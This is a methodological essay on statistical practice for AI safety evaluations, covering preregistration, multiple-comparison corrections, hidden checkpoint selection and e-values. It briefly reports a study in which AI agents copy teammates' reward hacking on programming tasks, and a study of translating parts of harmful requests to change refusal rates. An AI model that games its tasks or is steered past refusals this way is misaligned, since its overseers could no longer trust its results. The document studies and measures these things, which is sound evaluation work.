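| Model snapshots | 1: prior-0610. 2: new-1120. 3: new-1120 with filter version 7 |
| Items | 1,200 harmful prompts drawn at random from a private pool |
| Generations and settings | Two per prompt, temperature 1.0, limit of 4,000 tokens, standard system prompt |
| Judge | judge-0901 with prompt version 3. People also score the responses to 100 random prompts, for a corrected estimate alongside the main one |
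| Refusals and exclusions | A refusal or blocked request counts as not complying. After three technical failures, drop the prompt for all variants |
| Measures, in order | Harmful compliance, averaged per prompt. Then over-refusal on 600 harmless prompts, variant 3 against 1, descriptive only |
| Primary comparison | H13 on compliance |
| Tests | Paired t-test for each pair. The test of H13 also serves as the test of H123 |
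| Alpha | 5% for H13. After a rejection, 2.5% each for H12 and H23 |
| Margin | "No worse" means less than 2 points above variant 1 |
| Stopping rule | One run, no early analysis, no extra prompts |
| Pilot | 40 other prompts on variants 1 and 2, two revisions of the judge's prompt |

The rule on blocked requests matters because a filter often returns an empty response. If the evaluator treated every empty response as missing data, variant 3's score would omit the filter's successes, and the safeguards would look weaker than they are.

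The plan sets the significance level for H12 and H23 at 2.5% each because it also allows a claim that variant 3 is "no worse" than variant 1. If variant 3 is actually two or more points worse, the evaluator has up to a 2.5% chance of wrongly making that claim. At most one of H12 and H23 can be true in that case, so testing each at 2.5% keeps the total risk of a false claim to at most 5%.

The margin determines the number of prompts. In the earlier invented data, variants 1 and 3 disagreed on 31 of 500 shared prompts. At that rate, 1,200 prompts give about 80% power to support the "no worse" claim if the two variants are equally safe. The second generation per prompt raises the power slightly.

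Without a stopping rule, an evaluator can keep checking the results and stop when they look good. An evaluator who runs up to 1,200 prompts, tests at the 5% level after every 240, and stops at the first significant result has about a 14% chance of a false positive.

### Plans in AI research

Michelle Vaccaro proposes a template for such plans in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*. It covers exact model versions, the full text of every prompt, the access date for models used through a provider, limits on tokens and retries, and the judge's version and prompt. Researchers also state how they will handle refused or malformed responses and confirm that they haven't started collecting data. For a confirmatory analysis, they name the primary outcome, statistical test and decision rule. An evaluator with three variants should add the primary pair and the test of H123.

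Researchers who use the template also disclose their pilot runs, including how many versions of the prompt they tried, which models they tested and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. Vaccaro sees nothing improper in trying fifteen wordings, but the researcher may have kept the one that happened to produce the expected pattern. If a pilot is meant to shape the main study, researchers can register the rule beforehand, such as switching to harder items if accuracy exceeds 90%.

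To show how much these choices can matter, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of estimates to drift towards a number mentioned beforehand. The test's 2,430 specifications combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and the true answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. On an index where 0 means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6, the results ranged from strongly negative (estimates moved away from the anchor) to above 1. A researcher could have picked three models from different companies that all showed human-like anchoring and presented the result as robust.

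The simulation doesn't measure how often such a search produces a false finding. Each specification used a single question, and some of the spread is probably real variation between models and questions. A reader who sees only one specification can still be misled, because a result selected from real variation is just as unrepresentative of the other results as one selected from noise.

Horton and colleagues, who use language models as simulated economic agents, doubt that preregistration is worth the trouble when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes it easy to search for a result that works. Horton's objection is stronger for public models, since a sceptic can rerun the experiment with other prompts. But outsiders usually can't rerun a safety evaluation on an unreleased model, or on a version without its safeguards.

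Following a plan can mean giving up attractive results, as it did for Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*. They translated either the instruction in a harmful request ("write a script") or its harmful content, and compared how often models refused each version. After a pilot, they fixed six comparisons, three for each of two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek: the effect in Spanish, the effect in Chinese and the difference between the two. They recorded the list in the experiment's configuration and disclose that no outside registry held it.

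Three of the four language effects were about 5.3 percentage points, with unadjusted p-values of 0.013, 0.013 and 0.021. Holm's method raised all three to 0.065. The fourth effect was close to zero. Of the six planned comparisons, only the difference between Spanish and Chinese on DeepSeek remained significant, with an adjusted p-value of 0.002.

Either of two small changes to the plan would have produced a different headline result. Zhou and colleagues had a second judge score every response, and on its scores both Spanish effects are significant under Holm's method (p = 0.017 and 0.025). Both are also significant if the primary measure is unsafe compliance instead of refusal (p = 0.037 and 0.047). They report all these figures but keep to the measure and judge they had chosen.

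A procedure designed for three comparisons would have helped too. On each model, any two of the three hypotheses imply the third, as with H12, H13 and H23. If Zhou and colleagues had split alpha equally between the models and used Shaffer's method within each, the Spanish effect on DeepSeek would have had an adjusted p-value of about 0.026. Nobody can claim that result now because the p-values are already known.

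After examining the main results, Zhou and colleagues ran the same prompts on two more models and labelled this part exploratory. On one of them, Mistral Small 4, the Spanish effect was 13.7 points and survived a correction for all twelve comparisons across the four models, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The exploratory label is still right because they decided to add models after seeing the first two models' results.

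*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 preregistered experiments on whether AI agents copy each other's cheating on programming tasks. Before each experiment, Vaid wrote a protocol that fixed the sample size, primary outcome, comparisons, analysis code and expected range for each result. One experiment had three groups of 168 agents. Every agent saw a teammate's cheat, along with a record of how the system had responded. In one group the system had accepted the cheat, in another it had rejected it, and in the third it had accepted it and later reversed the decision. The reversal cut copying from 96% to 68%.

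Vaid dated and explained each amendment, which is good practice. But the protocols are in the project's own repository, and Vaid plans to release them only with the published article, so outsiders can't yet compare them with the results. Holm's method corrects only for the comparisons within each experiment, so if none of the effects were real, 17 independent experiments would have about a 58% chance of producing at least one false positive. That hardly matters for a difference as large as 96% against 68%, though it would for a marginal one. Vaid planned the pooled analysis of all the experiments after running them, and therefore treats the tests within each experiment as the confirmatory results.

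### How often researchers depart from their plans

Medicine has required registration for far longer than AI research, but compliance is poor. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) compared all 67 trial reports that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in 2015 with the trials' protocols or registry entries. The trial researchers had correctly reported 76% of their planned primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones. They had also added 365 new outcomes without saying so, more than five per trial. Goldacre and colleagues counted any openly declared change of plan as correct.

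All five journals had endorsed a guideline that forbids undeclared changes to outcomes. Goldacre and colleagues wrote to them about 58 of the trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two journals published none. An earlier review cited by Goldacre and colleagues found that changes to outcomes favoured significant results in about half the trials where anyone had examined this. Registration made it possible to find the discrepancies, but the journals had not acted on them before publication.

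The record in psychology is similar. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) examined 27 studies that had earned a journal's badge for preregistration. Two followed their plans completely, one disclosed all its deviations and nine disclosed none. In a larger sample, van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues found mismatches between plan and paper mainly in data collection, statistical models and exclusion criteria. Researchers often leave these details vague, and changing them can easily change the result of a significance test.

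*Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology* compares the hypotheses in 459 preregistrations with those in the articles that followed. It found that 52% of studies omitted at least one planned hypothesis, 57% added one and 18% changed a hypothesis's predicted direction. Researchers demoted a primary hypothesis in only two studies and promoted a secondary one in none. That is mildly encouraging for plans built around a primary comparison, although dropping one hypothesis and adding another can have the same effect as switching the primary one. The added and changed hypotheses were not clearly more likely to be significant, so the pursuit of low p-values does not explain all of the changes. *The Uptake of Preregistration* reports the same problem in sports science, where more than two-thirds of preregistered studies included a hypothesis missing from the original plan.

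It is less clear whether preregistration reduces false positives. In *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 others and found no clear difference in the share of significant results or in effect sizes. The preregistered studies did have larger samples, averaging 960 participants against 537. *Preregistration in practice* cites a more favourable comparison, in which 44% of registered reports had positive results, against 96% of ordinary articles. In a registered report, reviewers assess the plan before the researchers collect data. Researchers may save their riskier hypotheses for this format, which would explain part of the gap, but outside review of the plan probably helps too.

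A developer could do the same by having an outside evaluator approve the plan and later check the report against it. Otherwise, the plan may go unread, as many trial registrations do.

### Who can hold a confidential plan

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything in a plan. The plan may describe an unreleased model or contain prompts about weapons, and published test items could end up in later training data. The primary comparison, the alpha and the margin are rarely sensitive, so a developer can usually publish the statistical part of the plan, with neutral names for the variants, and seal only the test items and technical details.

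A developer can seal a file by publishing its cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from the contents. Anyone who later receives the file can recalculate the hash and see whether the developer has changed anything. But the hash doesn't prove that the developer published it before running the evaluation. A developer could also seal three plans, each naming a different primary pair, and reveal only the one that best suits the results. An outside holder can prevent this by listing every plan the developer deposits for a given evaluation.

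A government institute could hold the sealed plan. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, suggests that developers give sensitive details to an independent third party, such as an AI safety institute, and include its statement in the public report. The holder of a sealed plan could similarly confirm when it received the plan and whether the published comparisons match it.

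*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes confidential panels or approved auditors for NeurIPS papers. Authors would list each safety claim with the evidence needed to check it. If even a confidential reviewer can't see that evidence, the authors could mention the claim as context but not use it to justify a release. The same rule would work for plans. A developer who didn't show the plan to anyone outside could still publish the results but shouldn't call them confirmatory.

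Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer but answer to an outside organisation, are well placed to hold the plan. With enough access, they can check the logs for runs made before it was filed, which an external registry can't do. But they depend on the developer for that access and may need its permission to publish confidential details. Their agreement with the developer should let them state publicly, without its approval, whether a plan existed, when they received it and whether the report followed it. If they helped design the evaluation, someone else should check the report against the plan.

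### What current guidance requires

The STREAM checklist comes closest to requiring a plan. McCaslin and colleagues want reports to state what results would have overturned their conclusions, and whether the developer preregistered those conditions. They also want the exact model version, the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty. However, the checklist mainly concerns whether one model has reached a dangerous level of capability, so a report could satisfy the checklist without naming a primary comparison among three variants.

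In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, published *Best Practice*, a guide for outside evaluators. Its glossary calls preregistration best practice and describes it as agreeing and approving the experiments before work on the model begins. The guidance itself tells evaluators to define their objectives in advance, record each change to the prompts or settings, and keep the final test items separate from those used for tuning. It doesn't require them to name primary comparisons. It also excludes tests of refusals, tests of how models tend to behave, and the interpretation of results, so it doesn't cover most of the safety measures discussed here.

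The AAIMES Network's post *What information should AI evaluators share?* calls for confidence intervals in almost all evaluations and for disclosure of conflicts of interest. It notes that if two models score 83 and 87 out of 100, their overlapping intervals may leave no reason to think one is better. That is correct for those scores, but overlap is a poor general test. In the first invented example, the intervals for compliance rates of 8% and 12% also overlap (5.6% to 10.4% and 9.2% to 14.8%), but the p-value for the difference is 0.035. Evaluators who compare variants should report an interval for the difference.

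RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) covers evaluations from design to documentation and is partly for developers who must evaluate their models under the EU's AI Act. Juszczak and colleagues set a rule for clinical trials with several groups that the primary comparisons should be named in advance. Neither STREAM's checklist nor the network's guidance has an equivalent. Either could add one in a single line: "Which comparisons were primary, and on what date did you fix them?"

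### Setting out the results

The results table should have a row for every planned comparison, significant or not, and separate rows for any comparisons the evaluator added later. These results for the example plan are invented. Differences are in percentage points, and the 95% intervals are not adjusted for multiple comparisons.

| Comparison | Status | Difference (interval) | Raw p | Adjusted p |
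|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance, 3 minus 1 | Primary | −1.7 (−3.0 to −0.4) | 0.009 | **0.009** |
| Compliance, 2 minus 1 | Planned follow-up | 1.1 (−0.3 to 2.5) | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Compliance, 3 minus 2 | Planned follow-up | −2.8 (−4.1 to −1.5) | 0.00002 | **0.009** |
| Over-refusal, 3 minus 1 | Planned, descriptive | 2.4 (0.9 to 3.9) | 0.002 | None |
| Compliance on cybercrime prompts, 3 minus 1 | Unplanned, one of ten topics | 4.6 (0.5 to 8.7) | 0.03 | None |

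The evaluator can report that variant 3 complies less often than the previous release, and that the safeguards reduce compliance. The evaluator can't tell from the data whether the new training changed anything. The rise in over-refusal isn't a confirmed finding under this plan, but it belongs in the summary next to the fall in compliance because it appears to be a side effect of the safeguards.

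The evaluator should label the cybercrime result as exploratory, because comparing two equally compliant variants on ten topics would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 40% of the time. The result is still a warning sign, and the evaluator should repeat the comparison on fresh cybercrime prompts.

Readers can apply a different correction procedure if the report includes raw p-values, as they could with those published for the constitution-trained models. The *evalci* library prints a one-line summary with the difference, interval, p-value and number of items. For three variants, the evaluator has to add the adjusted p-value and the comparison's status in the plan.

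A list of deviations should follow the table. For each change, the evaluator gives the date, the reason, whether anyone had seen results by then, and the result under the original plan if it can still be computed. If the judge's provider withdraws the planned version halfway through the scoring, for example, the evaluator can rescore everything with the new version and publish both scores for the responses that have them. If the two versions disagree more about one variant than another, readers will know to be careful when comparing those variants.

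### Questions to ask of a published table

1. Which comparison did the evaluator name as primary, and when? If there is no answer, assume that the headline could have come from any of the three pairs.
2. Who held the plan, and could the developer have replaced it?
3. Does every planned comparison appear in the table?
4. How many comparisons did the evaluator run in total, including measures, topics and judges that the report leaves out? A Bonferroni correction for that number gives a rough and cautious check on the headline.
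5. Do the adjusted p-values fit the procedure? In closed testing, no pair can have an adjusted p-value below the global one.
6. Does the sample size count prompts or generations?
7. Is there an interval for each difference, or only for each variant's own score?
8. If the developer calls two variants "comparable", what was the margin, and does the interval for the difference stay within it?
9. How did the evaluator score blocked and empty responses, and did the same rule apply to all three variants?
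10. Did people check the judge's scores on each variant separately?

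## When the plan or the evaluation comes after the fact

Evaluators often decide to compare three variants long after the developer trained them, and sometimes after someone has already run the evaluation. A late plan doesn't always weaken the error guarantees. Closed testing requires the choice of tests to be independent of the data, so the guarantees depend on what the planner knew about the results, and the plan's date is only evidence of that.

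### Four late starts

The mildest case is when the model is old but nobody has run the evaluation. Every statistical guarantee still holds in full, because the randomness that a p-value accounts for comes from drawing items and generating responses, and neither has happened yet. The planner may use anything known about the models from other tests. Public benchmarks are the exception, since someone may already have published scores for the same models on the same items. An evaluator can rule this out by filing the plan first and then drawing items from a private pool, using a random seed that nobody could have known when the plan was filed, such as the next day's lottery numbers.

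In other cases the results exist but the planner hasn't seen them. The guarantees still hold, but it is harder to prove that the planner knew nothing about the results, because a colleague may have mentioned that the new model did badly. The best evidence comes from having a third person hold the scores, release them only after receiving the plan, and log who opened the file. That person can also give the planner a masked copy, with the three variant labels shuffled within each item. The planner can then see how often the judge failed and how many items separated the variants, but not which variant did better. Seeing the masked copy doesn't weaken error control for permutation tests, because they compare the real arrangement of labels with the shuffled ones, and the planner knows only what all the arrangements have in common. However, the mask has to hide blank responses, or they will reveal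 which variant has a filter.

A plan that names a primary pair has little value if the planner has already seen the results. The choice can still be credible if it follows a standing rule. For example, if a developer's last five reports all compared the previous release (variant 1) to the new model with added safeguards (variant 3), those reports show that the choice of H13 predates the data.

An outsider who re-analyses a published table, as in the worked analysis of constitution-trained models, usually knows the results too. The outsider could read only the methods and file a plan before turning to the results, but abstracts tend to state the main finding. Correcting for every p-value in the table accounts for the outsider's choice of comparisons, but not for the developer's choice of which results to print. As a rough check, dividing 0.05 by a p-value gives the number of comparisons that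 could be corrected for with Bonferroni's method before the result stopped being significant. In the HarmBench results for Mistral-Large, the difference between the subordinate and helpful-only models (p = 0.00009) would remain significant with about 550 comparisons. The difference between the virtuous and subordinate models (p = 0.031) would be significant only if it were the sole comparison.

### Which choices can wait

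Suppose an evaluator fixes a procedure without looking at the data, and in at least 95% of evaluations it makes no false positives anywhere in the family of comparisons. The evaluator can then wait for the results and choose any rejected hypothesis for the headline, because in those evaluations every rejected hypothesis marks a real difference.

A team that plans late must still choose its procedure before looking at the data, but classic closed testing and closed Tukey leave it little else to decide. Their global statistics, respectively the sum and the maximum of the three squared differences, stay the same however the variants are numbered. Closed Dunnett also requires a reference variant, and the single-pair gate requires a pair. Choosing either from the data amounts to running every version of the procedure and keeping the best result.

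The cost follows from the distribution of the range, the gap between the highest and lowest scores. If *k* variants are equal and their scores are independent normal variables with a standard error of 1, then

Pr(range > *r*) = 1 − *k* ∫ φ(*x*) [Φ(*x* + *r*) − Φ(*x*)]^(*k*−1) d*x*,

where φ is the normal density and Φ the cumulative probability. The formula takes each variant in turn as the lowest, with score *x*, and requires all the others to lie within *r* above it. A threshold of *c* standard errors for a difference between two variants corresponds to *r* = *c*√2.

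If the gate is placed on the largest observed difference, it opens whenever that difference reaches 1.96 standard errors, so *r* is 2.77 and the probability is 12.2%, the same as for three uncorrected tests. If the reference for closed Dunnett is chosen late, the largest of all three differences is compared with 2.21, a threshold meant for only two comparisons, so *r* is 3.13 and the probability is 6.9%.

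| Choice made after seeing the results | Chance of a false positive if all three are equal |
|---|---|
| Which rejected pair to emphasise, under any procedure fixed beforehand | 5% |
| Whichever of classic closed testing and closed Tukey rejects H123 | 5.5% |
| The reference for closed Dunnett | 6.9% |
| Which of two particular pairs gets the gate | 9.1% |
| Which of all three pairs gets the gate | 12.2% |

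Someone who writes the plan late should therefore use classic closed testing or closed Tukey, preferably whichever one an earlier document already names. In the first invented example, that means accepting an adjusted p-value of 0.084 or 0.088 for H12 instead of 0.035.

### The price of an open choice

An evaluator who can't or won't name a primary pair in advance pays in items. For 80% power at a threshold of *c*, the true difference must be *c* + 0.84 standard errors. The number of items grows with the square of that sum, so moving from the gate's threshold of 1.96 to closed Tukey's 2.34 requires

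(2.34 + 0.84)² / (1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 1.29

times as many. To detect compliance rates of 8% and 12%, the evaluator would need about 1,140 prompts per variant instead of 880.

The increase in items is usually less than 29%, because a large gap in another pair can also lead to the rejection of H123. The increase is about 25% if the third variant lies halfway between the two of interest, about 12% if it equals one of them, and nearly zero if it lies far outside them. An evaluator who knows which variant is the reference, but not which comparison matters more, can use closed Dunnett with at most 19% more items.

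This is cheap insurance against naming the wrong pair, except when experts grade every response by hand.

### Three variants chosen from many

These figures hold only if there were never more than three variants. Developers produce many checkpoints (saved versions of a model during training) and may evaluate dozens before choosing which to report. If the three in the published table include the best and worst of a larger set, the differences between them reflect chance variation across the whole set.

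The next table applies the range formula to equally safe checkpoints. The average gap is for 500 prompts per checkpoint and a true compliance rate of 10%. The last column gives the threshold that would keep the error rate at 5% if the developer disclosed the number of checkpoints.

| Checkpoints evaluated | Average gap, best to worst | False positives, extreme pair tested alone at 5% | False positives, extreme pair in a three-group closed Tukey test | Correct threshold |
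|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 points | 12% | 5% | 2.34 |
| 5 | 3.1 points | 29% | 13% | 2.73 |
| 10 | 4.1 points | 63% | 36% | 3.16 |

Ten equally safe checkpoints will on average produce a gap as large as the one between 8% and 12% in the first example. The three-group procedure only partly corrects for this, because the data for three variants contain no sign of the other seven. Similarity between the checkpoints doesn't help either. If they all answered the same prompts and every pair is equally similar, their scores differ less, but the standard error used in a paired test is also smaller.

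A developer is more likely to pick its safest-looking checkpoint and compare it with a fixed predecessor. If the candidates and the predecessor are all equally safe, a one-sided test at the 2.5% level will wrongly show the chosen checkpoint to be safer in about 9% of cases with five candidates, 14% with ten and 24% with 27, assuming separate samples of prompts. Here similarity between the candidates does lower the error rate, because near-copies give the developer fewer independent chances of a false positive.

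Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, reversed this calculation. Outsiders don't know how many candidates a developer tried, so they asked how many candidates a published lead could survive, depending on how alike the candidates are. In their main scenarios, 27 related variants require the same threshold as 5 to 19 independent ones. One claimed lead at the top of a public leaderboard was 2.61 standard errors. It would survive 13 to 17 hidden variants in two of their scenarios, but not 27. Another lead, of 3.01 standard errors, survived every adjustment they displayed.

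The correlation between the models' reported scores is what matters, and it can be much weaker than their answers suggest. In one family of fine-tuned models, the correlation was 0.90 across the pooled questions but only 0.46 for the ranked score, because the smaller of two benchmarks contributed most of the score's random variation. When Yang and Chen resampled whole subjects in the larger benchmark instead of single questions, the figure rose to 0.92. A developer can't dismiss the problem just by saying its checkpoints were nearly the same. The method also excludes candidates that a developer built in response to earlier scores on the same benchmark, as happens in a lot of safety training.

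### The Leaderboard Illusion

The best-known case of undisclosed variants concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where people give a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The votes are used to score the models and rank them publicly. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million of these contests and found that some companies had tested many unreleased variants without publishing the scores. They counted 27 from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on the site's separate ranking for vision models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

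Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names to see how much a second entry could help. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. In a simulation, the expected best score rose steadily with the number of variants tested. The paper's figures for the gain are inconsistent, with about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 from 20 in another.

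LMArena, the company that runs the site, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. In its own simulation, the gain from 50 identical entries with 3,000 votes each was about 11 points. It also noted that the two copies' confidence intervals overlapped. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, it argues that the gain in the original simulation combines real differences between variants with luck in measuring them. It considers helping a company find its best variant a legitimate use of a benchmark, so it counts only the luck as bias, and it argues that the luck averages out as new users keep voting after the release.

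Both sides are partly right. A 17-point gap between the copies is about 1.1 standard errors, which is what chance would produce. But a company that picks the luckier copy benefits from that chance. With intervals as wide as those in the experiment (about 21 points either way), the better of two identical entries would gain about 6 points on average, and the best of 50 would gain about 24. LMArena's figure of 11 points depends on more precise scores.

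The programmer Simon Willison thought the site's first reply skipped the main point, which was that companies could still enter dozens of models and quietly withdraw the losers. This rewards gaming and hides how well a company's models usually do. Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every score permanently and suggested limiting each company to, for example, three variants at a time. The site didn't go that far. Its current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still allows companies to test several variants privately, but marks a released model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted after the release.

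Collecting fresh votes after a variant is chosen keeps the luck involved in that choice out of the published score. This part of the defence usually doesn't apply to safety evaluations, because most use a fixed set of items and developers often publish the same score that helped them choose a checkpoint. Choosing the safest of ten checkpoints is good practice, but the developer should then test the chosen one again on items that played no part in the choice, and disclose the other nine.

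### Other choices that no correction repairs

Choosing a measure late raises the chance of a false positive, just as choosing a checkpoint late does. If an evaluator tests five unrelated measures and reports only the one that came out significant, that chance is still the 23% calculated earlier.

Choosing the test late does less harm, because different tests of the same data usually agree, but it can still change the result in a close case. In the plant data that Goeman and Solari analysed, the difference between the control and the second treatment was significant in two of four defensible tests.

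Unpublished runs are the hardest to detect. If three variants are equal and a developer runs the whole evaluation three times, each time on new items, it has a 14% chance of getting at least one significant result to publish. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* points out that such searches often leave no trace in the published work. Only someone with access to the developer's logs can count the runs.

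Adding items until the result is significant also breaks the guarantee. An evaluator who just misses significance may double the number of items and test the combined data. For two equal variants, doing this once raises the error rate from 5% to 8.3%. With no limit on the number of looks, a false positive is eventually certain. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) separates the effect of repeated looks from other faults in the tests. With six equally good models, two ordinary ranking methods had error rates of 3.3% and 3.6% at a single planned look, and exceeded their limit only when the researchers kept monitoring the results.

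### Selecting a set of findings afterwards

Sometimes an evaluator wants to browse the results and pick out whatever looks interesting. Goeman and Solari (2011), in *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research*, found a way to allow this with closed testing. The user chooses any set of hypotheses after seeing the data, and the procedure returns an upper limit on how many of them are true, meaning how many of the apparent findings are false. The method has four steps:

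1. List every hypothesis beforehand, and choose a test for each possible combination of them.
2. Run closed testing on all the combinations.
3. After looking at the results, select any set of hypotheses.
4. Find the largest group within the set whose joint hypothesis the procedure did not reject. With 95% confidence, the set contains no more false findings than the size of that group.

Step 4 works because the procedure has at least a 95% chance of making no false rejections. If it makes none, the limits are correct for every possible set at once, including the one the user chose.

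In one example, a drug has 16 possible side effects, with p-values from 0.02 to 0.50. None is significant after the usual corrections for multiple testing. But a researcher might notice that three of the effects, with p-values of 0.04, 0.04 and 0.08, involve the digestive tract. The method supports the claim that at least one of these three is real. It also shows that at least five of the ten effects with the smallest p-values are real, without identifying which five.

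The method adds little for a single safety measure with three variants, because at most one pair can be equal once H123 is false. It is more useful for screening fifty measures, where an evaluator could notice that several measures of deception had moved together and claim that a certain number of those changes were real.

The drug example relies on Fisher's method of combining p-values, which assumes independent tests, but measures scored on the same responses are rarely independent. Goeman and Solari also offer versions for dependent tests, but those detect less. One that allows certain kinds of positive dependence detects nothing in the side-effect data.

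Choosing the set late also weakens the conclusion. In a second example, with ten body measurements as possible predictors of weight, the method confirms at least one real predictor in a set of four chosen afterwards. It would have confirmed at least two if the researcher had named the same four beforehand. The method also can't help someone who invents a hypothesis after looking at the data, because step 1 needs a complete list. *Discussion of "Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research"* (Heller, 2011) addresses this harder problem, where the hypotheses or the tests aren't known at the start.

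### Extending an evaluation after a look

E-values let an evaluator look at the results and then decide whether to collect more. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical reform, describes an e-value as the winnings of someone who bets against the null hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. If it is true, a bettor who starts with 1 has at most a 5% chance of ever holding 20. The evaluator can therefore check after every item and reject the hypothesis as soon as the e-value reaches 20, or 1/α for a significance level of α.

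When two variants answer the same prompts, the game needs only the prompts on which they disagree. If the variants comply equally often, each is equally likely to be the one that complied when they disagree.

1. Before seeing any data, guess how lopsided the disagreements will be, for example 70% one way.
2. Put half the stake on each direction.
3. At each disagreement, multiply the half that guessed right by 1.4 (twice 0.7) and the other by 0.6 (twice 0.3).
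4. Add the two halves. The total is the e-value for that pair.
5. For H123, take the average of the three pairs' e-values. If it reaches 20, reject H123, and then reject any pair whose own e-value reaches 20.

This is closed testing again, with e-values in place of p-values, so it also limits the familywise error rate to 5%.

In the earlier example with 500 shared prompts, only the new model complied on 30 prompts and only the previous release complied on 10, which gives an e-value of about 73 for H12. The new model and its safeguarded version split 23 to 8, which gives 19 for H23. The remaining pair split 18 to 13, which gives 0.3. The average of the three e-values is 31, so the evaluator can reject H123 and H12 but falls just short of rejecting H23. McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.007 for H23, so the e-value method needs stronger evidence to reject it, but it lets the evaluator add prompts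 now. If the next disagreement between the new model and its safeguarded version is another prompt on which only the new model complies, the e-value rises to 27 and the evaluator can reject H23.

The evaluator has to set each bet before seeing the response it applies to. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) uses the same rule to rank language models, with bets that may depend on past results. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) also applies e-values to leaderboards.

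An ordinary test can't become an e-value of this kind once it has failed. Brannath and Fischer (2026) show in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* that a 5% test corresponds to a bet that pays 20 times the stake if the test rejects and nothing if it doesn't. An evaluator who planned such a test and missed significance has lost the whole stake, so multiplying by the results from new data still gives zero.

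A study is easier to salvage if the evaluator looks at the results before the planned end. Brannath and Fischer describe a rule from clinical trials for redesigning a study partway through, even if nobody planned to. Suppose an evaluator planned a 5% test after 1,200 prompts but looked after 600 and found a difference of 1.5 standard errors. Given that result, the planned test would have about a 10% chance of wrongly finding a significant difference if the variants were equal. The evaluator may therefore drop the remaining 600 prompts, draw any number of new ones, and test those alone at the 10% level.

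Evaluators who expect to run two rounds can plan a simpler rule, which is to calculate a p-value from each round and reject the hypothesis if the product of the two p-values is at most 0.0087. If the first p-value is 0.06, the second must be 0.145 or less. They can choose the size of the second round after seeing the first round's results, but they must fix the rule for combining the p-values before the first round begins.

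### Confirming on new items

Treating the first run as a pilot remedies any late choice. The evaluator can search that run freely for the most interesting pair, measure and checkpoint, then write a plan with one primary comparison and test it at the full 5% level on new items. Chance differences in the first run don't affect results on the new items, so the false positive rate is 5% even if the pair was the most extreme of a hundred.

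Running a pilot and then confirming its result on new prompts need not take many more responses than a single large evaluation. Suppose the pilot used 500 prompts on each of three variants. Confirming a difference between rates of 8% and 12% takes about 880 new prompts on each of two variants, for a total of about 3,260 responses. A single evaluation planned around the closed Tukey procedure would have needed up to about 3,420. This comparison slightly favors the two-stage approach because it assumes that the pilot identifies the right pair.

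The evaluator shouldn't use the gap from the pilot to decide how many new items to draw. A gap that stood out among many is probably an overestimate, and a confirmation test with only enough items to detect a gap that large will often miss a real but smaller difference. It is safer to draw enough items to detect the smallest difference that would change the decision.

Running the same items again produces new responses, but any chance imbalance in the items remains. If the first 500 prompts happened to include many that the new model handles badly, it will handle them badly again. As the evaluator averages more generations per item, a larger share of the remaining noise comes from the choice of items, because averaging reduces the random variation between responses.

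New generations on the same prompts are a fair test only of a claim about those prompts, because a false alarm is more likely to recur on them than on fresh ones. The earlier case assumed that every compliance rate is equally common among the prompts and that two equally compliant variants have a correlation of 0.5 across them. In that case, if a first run with ten generations per prompt gave a false alarm, a second run on the same prompts would repeat it in the same direction about 34% of the time. The figure is about 6% with one generation per prompt, and 2.5% on fresh prompts.

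Fresh items also need to come from new sandbox environments. If they are new prompts built from the same 26 environments, or paraphrases of the old prompts, much of the chance variation in the original results will carry over.

A comparison can't be confirmed if one of the variants no longer exists. Providers retire old models, and sometimes change a model without changing its name. When Zhou and colleagues ran their translated prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek, neither provider returned an identifier for the exact version, so the researchers attribute their results to the model names as of the test date. Someone who repeats the test under the same names may be testing different models.

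If only two of the three variants are still available, the evaluator can compare them on new prompts with a single test at the 5% level. For the retired variant, only the old responses remain. The evaluator could compare these with an available variant's responses to new prompts from the same pool, but any chance error in the old responses would carry over. With equal sample sizes, a false positive from the first run would recur about 18% of the time. Rerunning the available variants on the old prompts would instead carry over any chance error from the selection of those prompts. The evaluator can report either result as exploratory, but neither confirms the original finding.

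Developers can prevent this by keeping the weights, safeguards and settings of every variant in a published comparison until someone has had a chance to repeat the comparison. An outside evaluator can ask for that in the access agreement, before the first run.
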